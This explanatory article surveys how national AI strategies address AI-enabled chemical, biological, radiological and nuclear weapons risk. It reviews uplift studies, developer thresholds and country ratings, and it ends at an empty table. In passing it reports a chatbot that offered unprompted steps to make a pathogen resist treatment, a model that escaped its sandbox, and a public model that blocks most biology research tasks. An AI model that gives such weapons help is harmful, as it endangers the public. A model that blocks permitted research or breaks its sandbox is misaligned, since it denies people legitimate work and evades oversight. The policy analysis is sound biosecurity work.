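# Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Risk Provisions in National AI Strategies

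## What a CBRN provision in a national AI strategy is

A national AI strategy is a government-wide document that sets a country's aims for artificial intelligence and assigns the work of achieving them. This includes the executive orders and action plans that some countries use for the same purpose. A few governments also use their strategies to address the danger that people will use AI to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A CBRN provision is a passage where the government names that danger or orders someone to act on it. It may be one sentence in a list of risks or a page of instructions with deadlines.

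Such a provision is meant to produce an operational safeguard, which is a control applied to actual models, orders, laboratories or people. Examples include a developer testing a model before release and a DNA supplier refusing to fill an order. Only the safeguard would hinder a person trying to build a weapon, and it can take effect years after the provision is written.

### The weapons, and the two ways AI enters

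The four categories differ in how they do harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, defines each one. Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals, such as nerve agents, that injure by acting on the body's chemistry. Biological weapons are living organisms, or toxins derived from them, used to cause disease or death, such as smallpox and ricin. Radiological weapons harm through radiation or radioactive contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion as blast, heat and radiation. Some governments add explosives and use the acronym CBRNE.

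People working on biological risk often cite a chemical attack. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that AI could help the next such group. States and defenders could benefit too. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response as well as the weapons.

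AI can add to these risks in two ways. A general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, can help a person with little training to find, understand and troubleshoot work that only specialists used to manage. A biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes, can help a skilled person make something more dangerous than what occurs in nature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 roundtable at which experts spoke of general models lowering the barriers to harm and design tools raising the ceiling on how severe it could be.

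Chatbots and design tools call for different controls. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can monitor users' questions and refuse to answer. A design tool can be small, so a rule that applies only above a set amount of training computation (a compute threshold) may not cover it. Design tools can already produce working genomes. Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that 16 genomes designed with their Evo models had become functioning bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Those viruses are not dangerous to people, and someone still had to make the DNA and test it in a laboratory.

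Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, simplifies the path to harm to three stages: a model with CBRN capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. Most of the safeguards governments discuss would act between the first two.

### How strong the evidence of risk is

The usual measure of the danger is uplift, which is how much more progress a person can make towards a weapon with an AI system than without it. A chatbot provides no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would have found.

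In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026) reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 such questions. Leading experts averaged 22%, novices with a language model 28%, and the latest models by themselves 55% to 61%. The novices did much worse than the models they were using, so untrained people apparently do not get the full benefit of a chatbot's abilities. However, Scale Labs, which ran the novice study with SecureBio and two universities, found that novices with AI consistently outperformed a group that had only internet search.

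*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of whether this carries over to a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without being told which protocols or materials to use.

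Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished all three core tasks (5.2%). Of the 76 without it, 5 did (6.6%). That is a null result, though a weak one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few finishers they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. One or two lucky participants could have swung the outcome, as the nonprofit that ran the trial admits in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

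The finer measures, however, suggest some benefit from AI. Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks, which also included pipetting and measuring RNA. The difference was clearest in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, or even a small hindrance, but an effect above 2.6 times is unlikely.

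The real undertaking is harder than the trial, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But the models date from mid-2025, so a government weighing the result in late 2026 would face newer ones. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading the result as a worst-case estimate. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. If that advice, and not only a lack of laboratory practice, held the novices back, better models could change the outcome.

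Amazon's study is broader but tested only written plans. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in all four CBRN categories, some with a pre-release model and some with a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biological plans showed the least uplift, despite the attention biological risk gets. Amazon then altered the model, retested it and found it under the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses at what would have worked.

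For newer models, most of the public detail comes from developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July.

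In its September report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it cannot tell with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it assumes, out of caution, that the model does. Its biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it 0. The reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors and dose figures that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward.

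Mythos 5.2 was out by November, and Anthropic again judged that its model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Graders estimated that what teams did in 16 hours with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these numbers and agrees with the decision, but asks how high the number would have to be to trigger the threshold. The question is fair because Anthropic sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached it. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision calls for independent risk assessments.

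People who think the risk is overstated point out that many steps must all succeed. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, observes that seven steps with a 50% chance each have less than a 1% chance of all succeeding, and that AI helps mostly with the planning, while the remaining steps need physical work, equipment and experience. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity relatively limited and worries more about models trained on biological data, according to the Greek news site Enikos.

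Applying the trial's 1.4-fold gain to all seven steps in Olvera's calculation would raise the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, and the overall chance from under 1% to about 8%. There is no evidence that AI produces such gains along a whole chain. The trial's model put the gain for the three core tasks together at about 1.3 times, with no sign that the gains multiplied. Still, a low chance of success per attempt is less reassuring if many more people can make an attempt.

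Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the case for urgency in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He argues that few people have both the wish to kill on a large scale and the skill to do it, and that AI could supply the skill. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests models for AI companies, described a chatbot that explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and then offered further steps unprompted. The companies say such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a "societal-scale bioweapon incident" was possible within a year.

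Governments have to write CBRN provisions with limited evidence, some of it outdated. Nobody has yet documented an AI-enabled biological attack, and evaluations can take so long that the models they tested are obsolete by the time officials read the results. One participant at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable noted that the research shaping policy in 2025 had tested models from 2022. The Federation advises against reading too much into either impressive outputs or today's bottlenecks.

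### Whom each kind of document binds

A national AI strategy commits the government that publishes it, but does not by itself impose legal duties on AI companies, universities or DNA suppliers. *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers AI in security and defence. It advises governments to use a strategy to assign roles, secure funding and staff, adopt an implementation plan, and provide for oversight, verification and review.

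Legislatures pass statutes, courts enforce them, and a new government cannot drop them by publishing a new plan. A statute therefore counts as follow-through on a strategy, not as a strategy. The United States has few relevant statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the only overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties is the one behind the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain agents and toxins, and Congress has passed no law that gives broad regulatory powers over AI.

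An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It applies to private parties only where a statute already gives an agency the power, or where the government attaches conditions to its funding. The November 2026 US policy on synthetic DNA uses funding conditions to require anyone who receives federal life sciences money to buy from certified suppliers. This purchasing rule does not cover laboratories that take no federal money. The next president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress.

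Voluntary agreements bind those who join, mostly through reputation. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily follow a common protocol for checking DNA orders and customers. A company's own policy is a weaker commitment still, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic puts its own commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to set out how it meets legal duties such as those in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A company's policy can still produce safeguards quickly. The public version of Anthropic's November model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

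### Six levels of implementation

A scale from 0 to 5 shows how far a government has taken a provision. The table follows an invented example, in which a country promises to have developers test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability.

| Level | Meaning | The invented provision |
|---|---|---|
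| 0 | Silent | The government publishes an AI strategy about hospitals, schools and chips. It contains nothing on weapons. |
| 1 | Risk named | The next edition has a sentence warning that AI could help people make biological weapons. No official has to do anything. |
| 2 | Task assigned | The government tells its technology ministry to write testing rules within a year. |
| 3 | Instrument issued | The ministry publishes a regulation with a test and a reporting form, to take effect in January. |
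| 4 | Duty in force | January comes. A developer that releases a frontier model without running the test now breaks the law. |
| 5 | Compliance checked in practice | Inspectors collect the test records, rerun some of the tests, and stop one release because the developer had skipped half the questions. |

The largest gap is often between levels 2 and 4, where a ministry has to find staff, decide what the test should contain and deal with the companies' objections. If developers in the invented country run tests voluntarily in the meantime, people may be somewhat safer, but the provision stays at level 2 because the developers could stop at any time. A provision can also drop to a lower level when a new government withdraws the regulation. A provision that calls only for a study may be complete at level 3, because a study imposes no duty on anyone.

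The level does not measure a provision's quality. A poor test that inspectors enforce strictly is at level 5, even though a model that passes it might still give someone help with a pathogen.

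## Which national AI strategies address CBRN misuse and which do not

Few national AI strategies deal with CBRN misuse, and most that do cover it only briefly. The United States has gone furthest. The British government gave officials a monitoring task in 2023, and a Chinese standards committee has published two frameworks that cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Australia's plan has half a sentence on synthetic biology and AI. Researchers who examined Indian and African policy found nothing on the use of AI to make biological weapons.

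The table uses only levels 0 to 2 of the implementation scale because a strategy cannot reach a higher level by itself. The ratings for Britain and Australia are based on what their governments wrote about risk and safety. The British texts are the *National AI Strategy* (2021) and the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The Australian text is *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the National AI Plan.

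The other ratings rely on secondary sources. For the Chinese frameworks, these are *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, and an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Indian rating follows Ramakrishnan's *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence* (2024), and the African ratings follow *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* by Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026). For the United States, a summary of the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists biosecurity measures, and a commentary in The Strategist, *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), describes the main measure.

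| Country and document | Date | CBRN categories named | Task, and who has it | Level | Rated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AI Action Plan | July 2025 | At least biological | DNA suppliers must screen orders and verify customers | 2 | US government; The Strategist |
| United Kingdom, National AI Strategy | September 2021 | None | Officials must study "catastrophic risks" in general | 0 | UK government |
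| United Kingdom, AI regulation white paper | March 2023 | Biological | A central risk function in government must monitor the risk | 2 | UK government |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Nuclear, biological, chemical (and missiles) | Developers must keep sensitive weapons data out of training | 2 | DLA Piper |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 2025 | Nuclear, biological, chemical (and missiles) | Not rated | At least 1 | Carnegie Endowment |
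| Australia, National AI Plan | December 2025 | Biological, by implication | Home Affairs coordinates a group on synthetic biology and AI | 1 | Australian government |
| India, AI policy up to late 2024 | December 2024 | None on biology | None | 0 | Ramakrishnan |
| Nigeria, National AI Strategy | 2024 | None on biology | None | 0 | Masisi and colleagues |
| Kenya, National AI Strategy | 2025–2030 | None on biology | None | 0 | Masisi and colleagues |
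| Ethiopia, National AI Policy | Undated | None on biology | None | 0 | Masisi and colleagues |
| South Africa, draft AI policy | Withdrawn | None on biology | None | 0 | Masisi and colleagues |

The 0 for Britain's 2021 strategy means that neither its list of actions nor its section on AI risk contains the words chemical, biological, nuclear, weapon, biosecurity or dual-use. For India and the African countries, a 0 means that the researchers found nothing on AI-aided biological weapons or design. They did not look for chemical, radiological or nuclear provisions.

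Several important texts have no rating: Britain's 2025 action plan, China's 2017 AI plan, and the strategies of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France, Germany, Brazil and the Gulf states. A missing rating does not mean that a text omits CBRN misuse. The EU recognises the risk of AI-enabled chemical and biological attacks in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to The Strategist, but that code accompanies the EU's AI Act and is not a strategy.

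None of the rated passages from outside the United States mentions radiological weapons. The British and Australian passages address only biological risks, while the Chinese committee's passage addresses chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together.

### Britain

The UK's 2021 national AI strategy treats extreme AI risks as serious but does not mention CBRN weapons. It expresses concern about "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a future AI with broad human-level abilities that pursues goals people did not intend. Its nearer-term concerns are deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. The government told its Office for AI to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks, and promised to work with national security staff, defence staff and researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent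 catastrophic risks".

A biological attack would fit that last phrase, but a department could have fulfilled the promise by studying something else.

In the white paper published eighteen months later, the UK government planned a central team to monitor AI risks that cut across the economy, including high-impact, low-probability risks such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and "AI biosecurity risks". The government reasoned that many AI risks do not fall neatly within one regulator's remit, so they might go unaddressed. The team would keep a register of AI risks, rank them, and propose remedies for priority risks that no regulator covered, such as changing a regulator's remit.

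The white paper assigns this task to someone, so it barely reaches level 2. The passage sets no deadline, requires no test and places no obligations on developers. In the same passage, ministers wrote that their approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk rather than intervening in all cases". They also chose not to give their wider AI principles legal force at first.

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response* announced targeted consultations on the risk register and made a case for introducing binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models at a later date. After a change of government, the UK published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), whose stated aims are faster adoption of AI, economic growth and jobs.

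Much of what Britain does about CBRN misuse lies outside its AI strategies. It updated its Biological Security Strategy in 2023. According to The Strategist, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also has a standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, so its work covers chemical weapons, which the white paper's passage does not.

### China

The Chinese frameworks come from TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body. TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September 2024 to implement the government's Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework is guidance rather than a law or a strategy issued by China's cabinet, so it counts as a national AI strategy only in a loose sense. It is still worth comparing with the others because it covers AI safety across the whole economy and addresses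 weapons more directly than the British or Australian texts.

In the first version, the committee told developers not to train models on sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to DLA Piper. The idea is that a model can reveal less of this material if it was never trained on it. This instruction is more specific than anything in the British white paper, because developers can follow it without waiting for a government team to finish a register.

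Deciding which data are sensitive is hard. A weapon's design is obviously sensitive, but much of the chemistry behind a nerve agent also appears in work on pesticides, and a paper on how a virus infects cells is useful to people making vaccines. A developer that removed all data with a conceivable link to weapons would have a model that was poor at ordinary science.

In version 2.0, TC260 listed loss of control over knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a real-world threat. It explained that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, China Daily reports. The Carnegie Endowment calls the passage "perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government" that training data includes dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

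A rule about training data cannot be enough if some of that knowledge gets into models anyway. Developers would also have to control what the finished model tells its users, and governments would want someone to test whether those controls work. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards project in China, describes a rewritten set of safety guidelines with detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. Some of those recommendations may apply to weapons knowledge, so the rating for version 2.0 is a minimum.

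### Australia

Australia announced its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. In the relevant passage, a list of actions on AI security, the plan states that the Home Affairs department, intelligence agencies and police will continue to "proactively mitigate the most serious risks posed by AI". It credits Home Affairs with "coordinating a multiagency group on synthetic biology and AI" (synthetic biology is the engineering of organisms and genetic material).

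The chapter does not state the group's purpose, and the words chemical, nuclear, weapon and biosecurity do not appear in it. Misuse is the obvious subject, since Home Affairs leads on national security policy for AI, but readers have to infer this. Level 1 is a compromise between the 0 a strict reader would give because the plan names no CBRN danger and the 2 a generous reader would give because a named department is already doing the work.

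The plan also set up an Australian AI Safety Institute to "monitor, test and share information on emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms". The institute monitors advanced models, including agents that can pursue goals on their own, according to the Australian government's *AI safety science*. Testing whether models can help with weapons would fit that mission, but the safety chapter does not call for it.

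Four months before the plan appeared, the commentary in The Strategist called for mandatory guardrails on high-risk and general-purpose AI, a system for reporting AI incidents, and a review of the rules on DNA synthesis and new chemical compounds. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* explains that the government decided against mandatory guardrails and chose to build on existing law. For a major AI incident, the government would rely on its general crisis framework while it considered how AI harms fit into that framework. The safety chapter contains nothing on DNA synthesis.

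Australia can also take up CBRN misuse involving AI in the Australia Group, which it first convened after Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984. The group's members coordinate export controls so that buyers cannot exploit differences between countries. According to The Strategist, members have already discussed the dual-use problems that AI raises. A decision by the group could affect trade in chemical and biological materials without any change to Australia's AI plan.

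### What surveys of other countries found

*Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, provides the broadest count. Of the 141 Global South countries it assessed, 27%, or about 38, had a national AI strategy. None of those strategies addressed biosecurity. The African Union's draft AI policy and the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) did not address it either.

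NTI's study is undated, but it was written between November 2023, when governments signed the Bletchley Declaration it mentions, and February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit it treats as upcoming. Its result is therefore at least a year and a half old. NTI's published summary gives totals but does not list the countries or explain how the researchers searched each text, so an outsider cannot easily repeat the count.

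The 27% also depends on what counts as a strategy. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*, a scoping review, reports much lower coverage for 2022, with strategies in 7.4% of low- and middle-income countries and in 4 of Africa's 54 countries. Four out of 54 is 7.4%, so the review may have reported one African count twice. A broader definition would raise the share of countries with a strategy, and it could also add a document that mentions biosecurity, in which case the number of strategies that do so would no longer be zero.

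Richer countries' strategies were only somewhat better. NTI found that when they mentioned biosecurity at all, they mostly discussed reporting requirements and intentions to assess risks. Most also excluded small, specialised models, which can include biological design tools.

Masisi and colleagues published a newer review, covering Africa, in August 2026. It combined academic literature with laws, national policies and regional frameworks. They chose documents for their relevance to AI, biosafety and biosecurity and did not take a sample or attempt a full count. Their review can therefore show what particular countries wrote, but it cannot be used to calculate a percentage comparable to NTI's.

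The gap that NTI had found remained in the countries examined most closely. Nigeria's 2024 strategy covers computing infrastructure, home-grown models and the use of AI in farming, health care, education and public administration, but does not address AI-assisted pathogen design. Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 favours flexible regulation that leaves room for private companies, and it too concentrates on software. Ethiopia's policy extends to national defence, but its oversight does not cover biological research. South Africa's draft included principles for responsible AI but did not mention systems that can generate biological designs. The government withdrew that draft before adopting it, after people questioned the integrity of the evidence behind it.

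Masisi and colleagues also checked whether other laws filled the gap. Data protection acts in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt, Uganda and Ghana protect personal information, but none treats genetic sequences as data that could help someone make something harmful. Biosafety laws mostly apply once physical material exists. Ethiopia's, for example, covers the import, export, transit, contained use and release of modified organisms. Nigeria went further in 2019 by extending its biosafety agency's powers to gene editing and synthetic biology.

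None of the laws and policies in the review requires scientists to disclose that they used AI to design an experiment. If a researcher used a model to alter a viral protein and then applied for permission to do the laboratory work, the biosafety committee would look at the organism, the containment and the staff's qualifications. It might never learn that the change came from a model, or ask what else the model had generated.

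Ramakrishnan, of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, found that at the end of 2024 India's official discussion of AI included ethics and health research but not the misuse of biological AI tools for weapons. India also had no comprehensive biosecurity framework that covered bioweapons. It may have changed course in the nearly two years since.

### Why a government might leave the subject out

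Governments seldom explain why they leave a topic out of a strategy, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what the documents contain and how officials divide the work.

One reason some strategies omit CBRN misuse is that their countries have no frontier AI developer to regulate. The Global North builds most AI models, as NTI acknowledges. A government without a frontier developer on its territory has little use for a clause about testing models before release, and its officials may be unable to get the access such tests need.

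Most strategies are also economic plans. African governments mainly present AI as a route to growth and better public services, and their rules concern ethics, fairness and privacy. Some richer countries also focus on the economy. The UK's 2025 plan is about adoption and growth, and IAPP describes Australia's as a turn towards investment after the government had put more emphasis on safety.

The division of work between ministries probably explains many of the other cases. Masisi and colleagues report that in much of Africa, environment ministries handle biosafety, defence or security bodies handle biosecurity, and digital ministries write the AI strategy. Botswana has an act that prohibits biological and toxin weapons and an authority for CBRN weapons, which employs one of the review's authors. Its digital strategy, SmartBots, treats AI as a tool of economic change. *Convergence of Biotechnologies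 and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Singapore institute RSIS, finds the same separation between life sciences and AI governance and warns that it leaves blind spots.

Britain's 2021 strategy left much of the security work to others. It deferred emerging technologies to a forthcoming National Resilience Strategy and military AI to the Ministry of Defence. A drafter can reasonably leave out a danger that another department is expected to cover, but if that department expects the same of the drafter, neither will cover it.

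A government may also have considered the threat and judged it low. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat is low in India. The armed groups that worry the Indian state most are separatists and ethnic nationalists, who want popular support or international recognition and would lose both by spreading disease. A lone scientist would need specialised equipment over a long period and would run a high risk of arrest. But she wrote before the latest models appeared, and her argument depends partly on AI models being unable to supply practical laboratory skill. Her reasoning about motives also barely applies to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which was not seeking broad approval.

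Concern about publicity could also lead a careful official to keep such passages short. Ramakrishnan cites US intelligence work on al-Qaeda, which tried to make a biological weapon between 1997 and 2001. On this account, the group became interested partly because American officials had been warning that such weapons were cheap and easy to make. A strategy that publicized how easily AI could help a bioterrorist might have the same effect. Ramakrishnan still wants officials to speak publicly, but to stress how difficult these weapons are to make, while also assessing the threat and testing models.

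Some governments may lack people who understand both AI and CBRN risks. Masisi and colleagues describe biosafety staff who know pathogens and containment but have little training in AI, and AI officials who know about bias and data protection. Such a ministry could copy a sentence on bioweapons from another country's strategy, but it would struggle to put it into practice.

### Whether silence matters where nobody builds frontier models

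Omitting duties on developers from these strategies probably does little harm if a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable models, because rules in those countries protect everyone. A clause in Ethiopia's policy would then add little. Kenya has no frontier developers, so a Kenyan requirement to test for biological uplift would not bind any company there. NTI accepts part of this argument, since it advises Global South governments to press for strong rules in the countries where developers work.

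The argument is much weaker for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download and run. The Strategist warns that these models are available wherever there is an internet connection and that users can get around their safeguards more easily. Once someone has a copy, the developer's government cannot switch it off, and the authorities where that person lives may be the only ones able to notice how it is being used.

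Developers other than frontier companies can also build biological design tools. A university group in a country with little or no AI industry could release a capable tool, and the main danger might be to people in other countries. Ramakrishnan describes a scenario in which a foreigner misuses an open-source tool built by Indian researchers and India has no framework for responding.

African laboratories often order DNA from abroad, so foreign companies decide how carefully to check the orders. A scientist could design a sequence in one country, have a company in a second make it and test it in a third. Masisi and colleagues warn that this makes it unclear which authority is responsible. A government with no AI company or DNA manufacturer can still use its research funding to encourage screening, by requiring grant recipients to buy from suppliers that screen orders, as the United States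 does. Ramakrishnan recommends that India adopt a similar rule and make screening compulsory for companies.

People in countries whose AI strategies omit CBRN misuse are also exposed to its consequences. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (O'Prey and Teran) describes a fictional exercise in which senior leaders respond to a pandemic caused by an extremist group that used AI to engineer a new enterovirus. The scenario involves more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, though these invented figures don't indicate how likely such an event is. A virus that spreads between people would spread beyond the countries that build AI models, and many governments are poorly prepared for it. NTI reports that 178 countries score below 50 out of 100 for systems meant to prevent deliberate biological events.

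An AI strategy's silence on CBRN misuse is easier to defend if another document covers the subject. Britain's biological security work, for example, would continue even if no AI plan mentioned it again. But many countries have no such document. Of the 195 countries assessed in the 2021 Global Health Security Index, more than 100 had no biosecurity framework and around 40 had extremely limited ones, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. In those countries, if the AI strategy omits biosecurity, probably no official is responsible for it.

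Adding a sentence on CBRN misuse to a national AI strategy might not help much. NTI wants governments to address AI and biosecurity in both their AI strategies and their biosecurity policies, as a step towards legislation. Masisi and colleagues would instead start by adding questions about AI to laboratories' existing biosafety reviews and setting basic expectations for DNA screening. Speakers at an India-focused session covered in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* doubted that one central authority in Delhi could do the work. They wanted more powerful biosecurity offices, and review panels trained in both AI and biosafety.

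The second approach looks quicker for a country that already has working biosafety committees. A committee can add a question to its application form this year asking whether an AI model designed the sequence, whereas a new strategy may take years and may never get past the draft stage, as happened in South Africa. Countries without such committees have no form to amend, so they could reasonably begin with a strategy that gives a named ministry the job, with money and a deadline.

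## The United States: CBRN tasks in successive AI orders and plans

Since October 2023, presidents from both parties have assigned US agencies tasks on CBRN misuse of AI. Joe Biden assigned tasks, most with deadlines, in an executive order and a national security memorandum. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the memorandum in June 2026. Between the two revocations, his administration published an AI Action Plan that kept two of the largest tasks, testing frontier models and screening DNA orders, but set no deadline for either.

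### Executive Order 14110 (October 2023)

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Section 4.4 covers AI and CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The first half of the section commissions studies, and the second half concerns synthetic DNA and RNA.

In clause 4.4(a)(i), Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to study how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats and how AI could help counter them. DHS had to consult the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. It also had to tell the president which types of model posed a risk and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, release and use. The study could therefore have become a basis for binding rules.

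Clause 4.4(a)(ii) gave the Department of Defense 120 days, until 27 February 2024, to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a second study. The National Academies had to assess how AI could increase biological risks, including through models trained on biological data, and how it could reduce them. They also had to consider what might follow if developers trained models on pathogen data that the government owns or pays for. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that this question mattered because the government owns, funds or contributes to many biological databases, including some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. The deadline applied only to signing the contract, and the clause set no date for finishing the study.

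The DNA half, 4.4(b), has four linked clauses:

- **(i) A screening framework.** The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen orders. It had to include criteria for identifying dangerous sequences, methods for checking customers, and a process for reporting suspicious activity.
- **(ii) Technical standards.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 180 days to start work with industry on specifications for screening, secure handling of the databases of dangerous sequences, and ways to check that a supplier's system meets the standard.
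- **(iii) A funding condition.** Within 180 days of the framework, agencies that fund life sciences research had to require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that follow it. A supplier's own statement that it did so could be enough.
- **(iv) Stress tests.** DHS had the same 180 days to work out how to test suppliers' screening, and then had to report the results every year.

A supplier could lawfully ignore the framework, but it would lose its federally funded customers. The deadlines in the last two clauses did not start to run until OSTP had finished the work required by the first.

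Biden's order also gave the Department of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and required it to develop guardrails against them. NIST had the same period to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, including in biosecurity. A council of the government's chief data officers had 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews of federal data that could help someone make CBRN weapons. Agencies then had 180 days to review their own data. The White House was concerned that datasets that were harmless alone could be dangerous when combined.

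Only one of these tasks put a direct duty on AI developers. Biden told the Department of Commerce to require, within 90 days, reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". The definition covers large general models that could, among other dangers, make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards. Companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supply for national defence.

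### The national security memorandum of October 2024

Biden had also asked his staff to propose a memorandum on AI and national security. He signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. It is usually called NSM-25 and is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

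The memorandum divided model testing between agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would lead unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks. The Department of Energy would lead tests for nuclear risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests of models can involve classified weapons data that a civilian standards body would not normally handle.

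The table lists the dated CBRN tasks, with deadlines counted from the day Biden signed.

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
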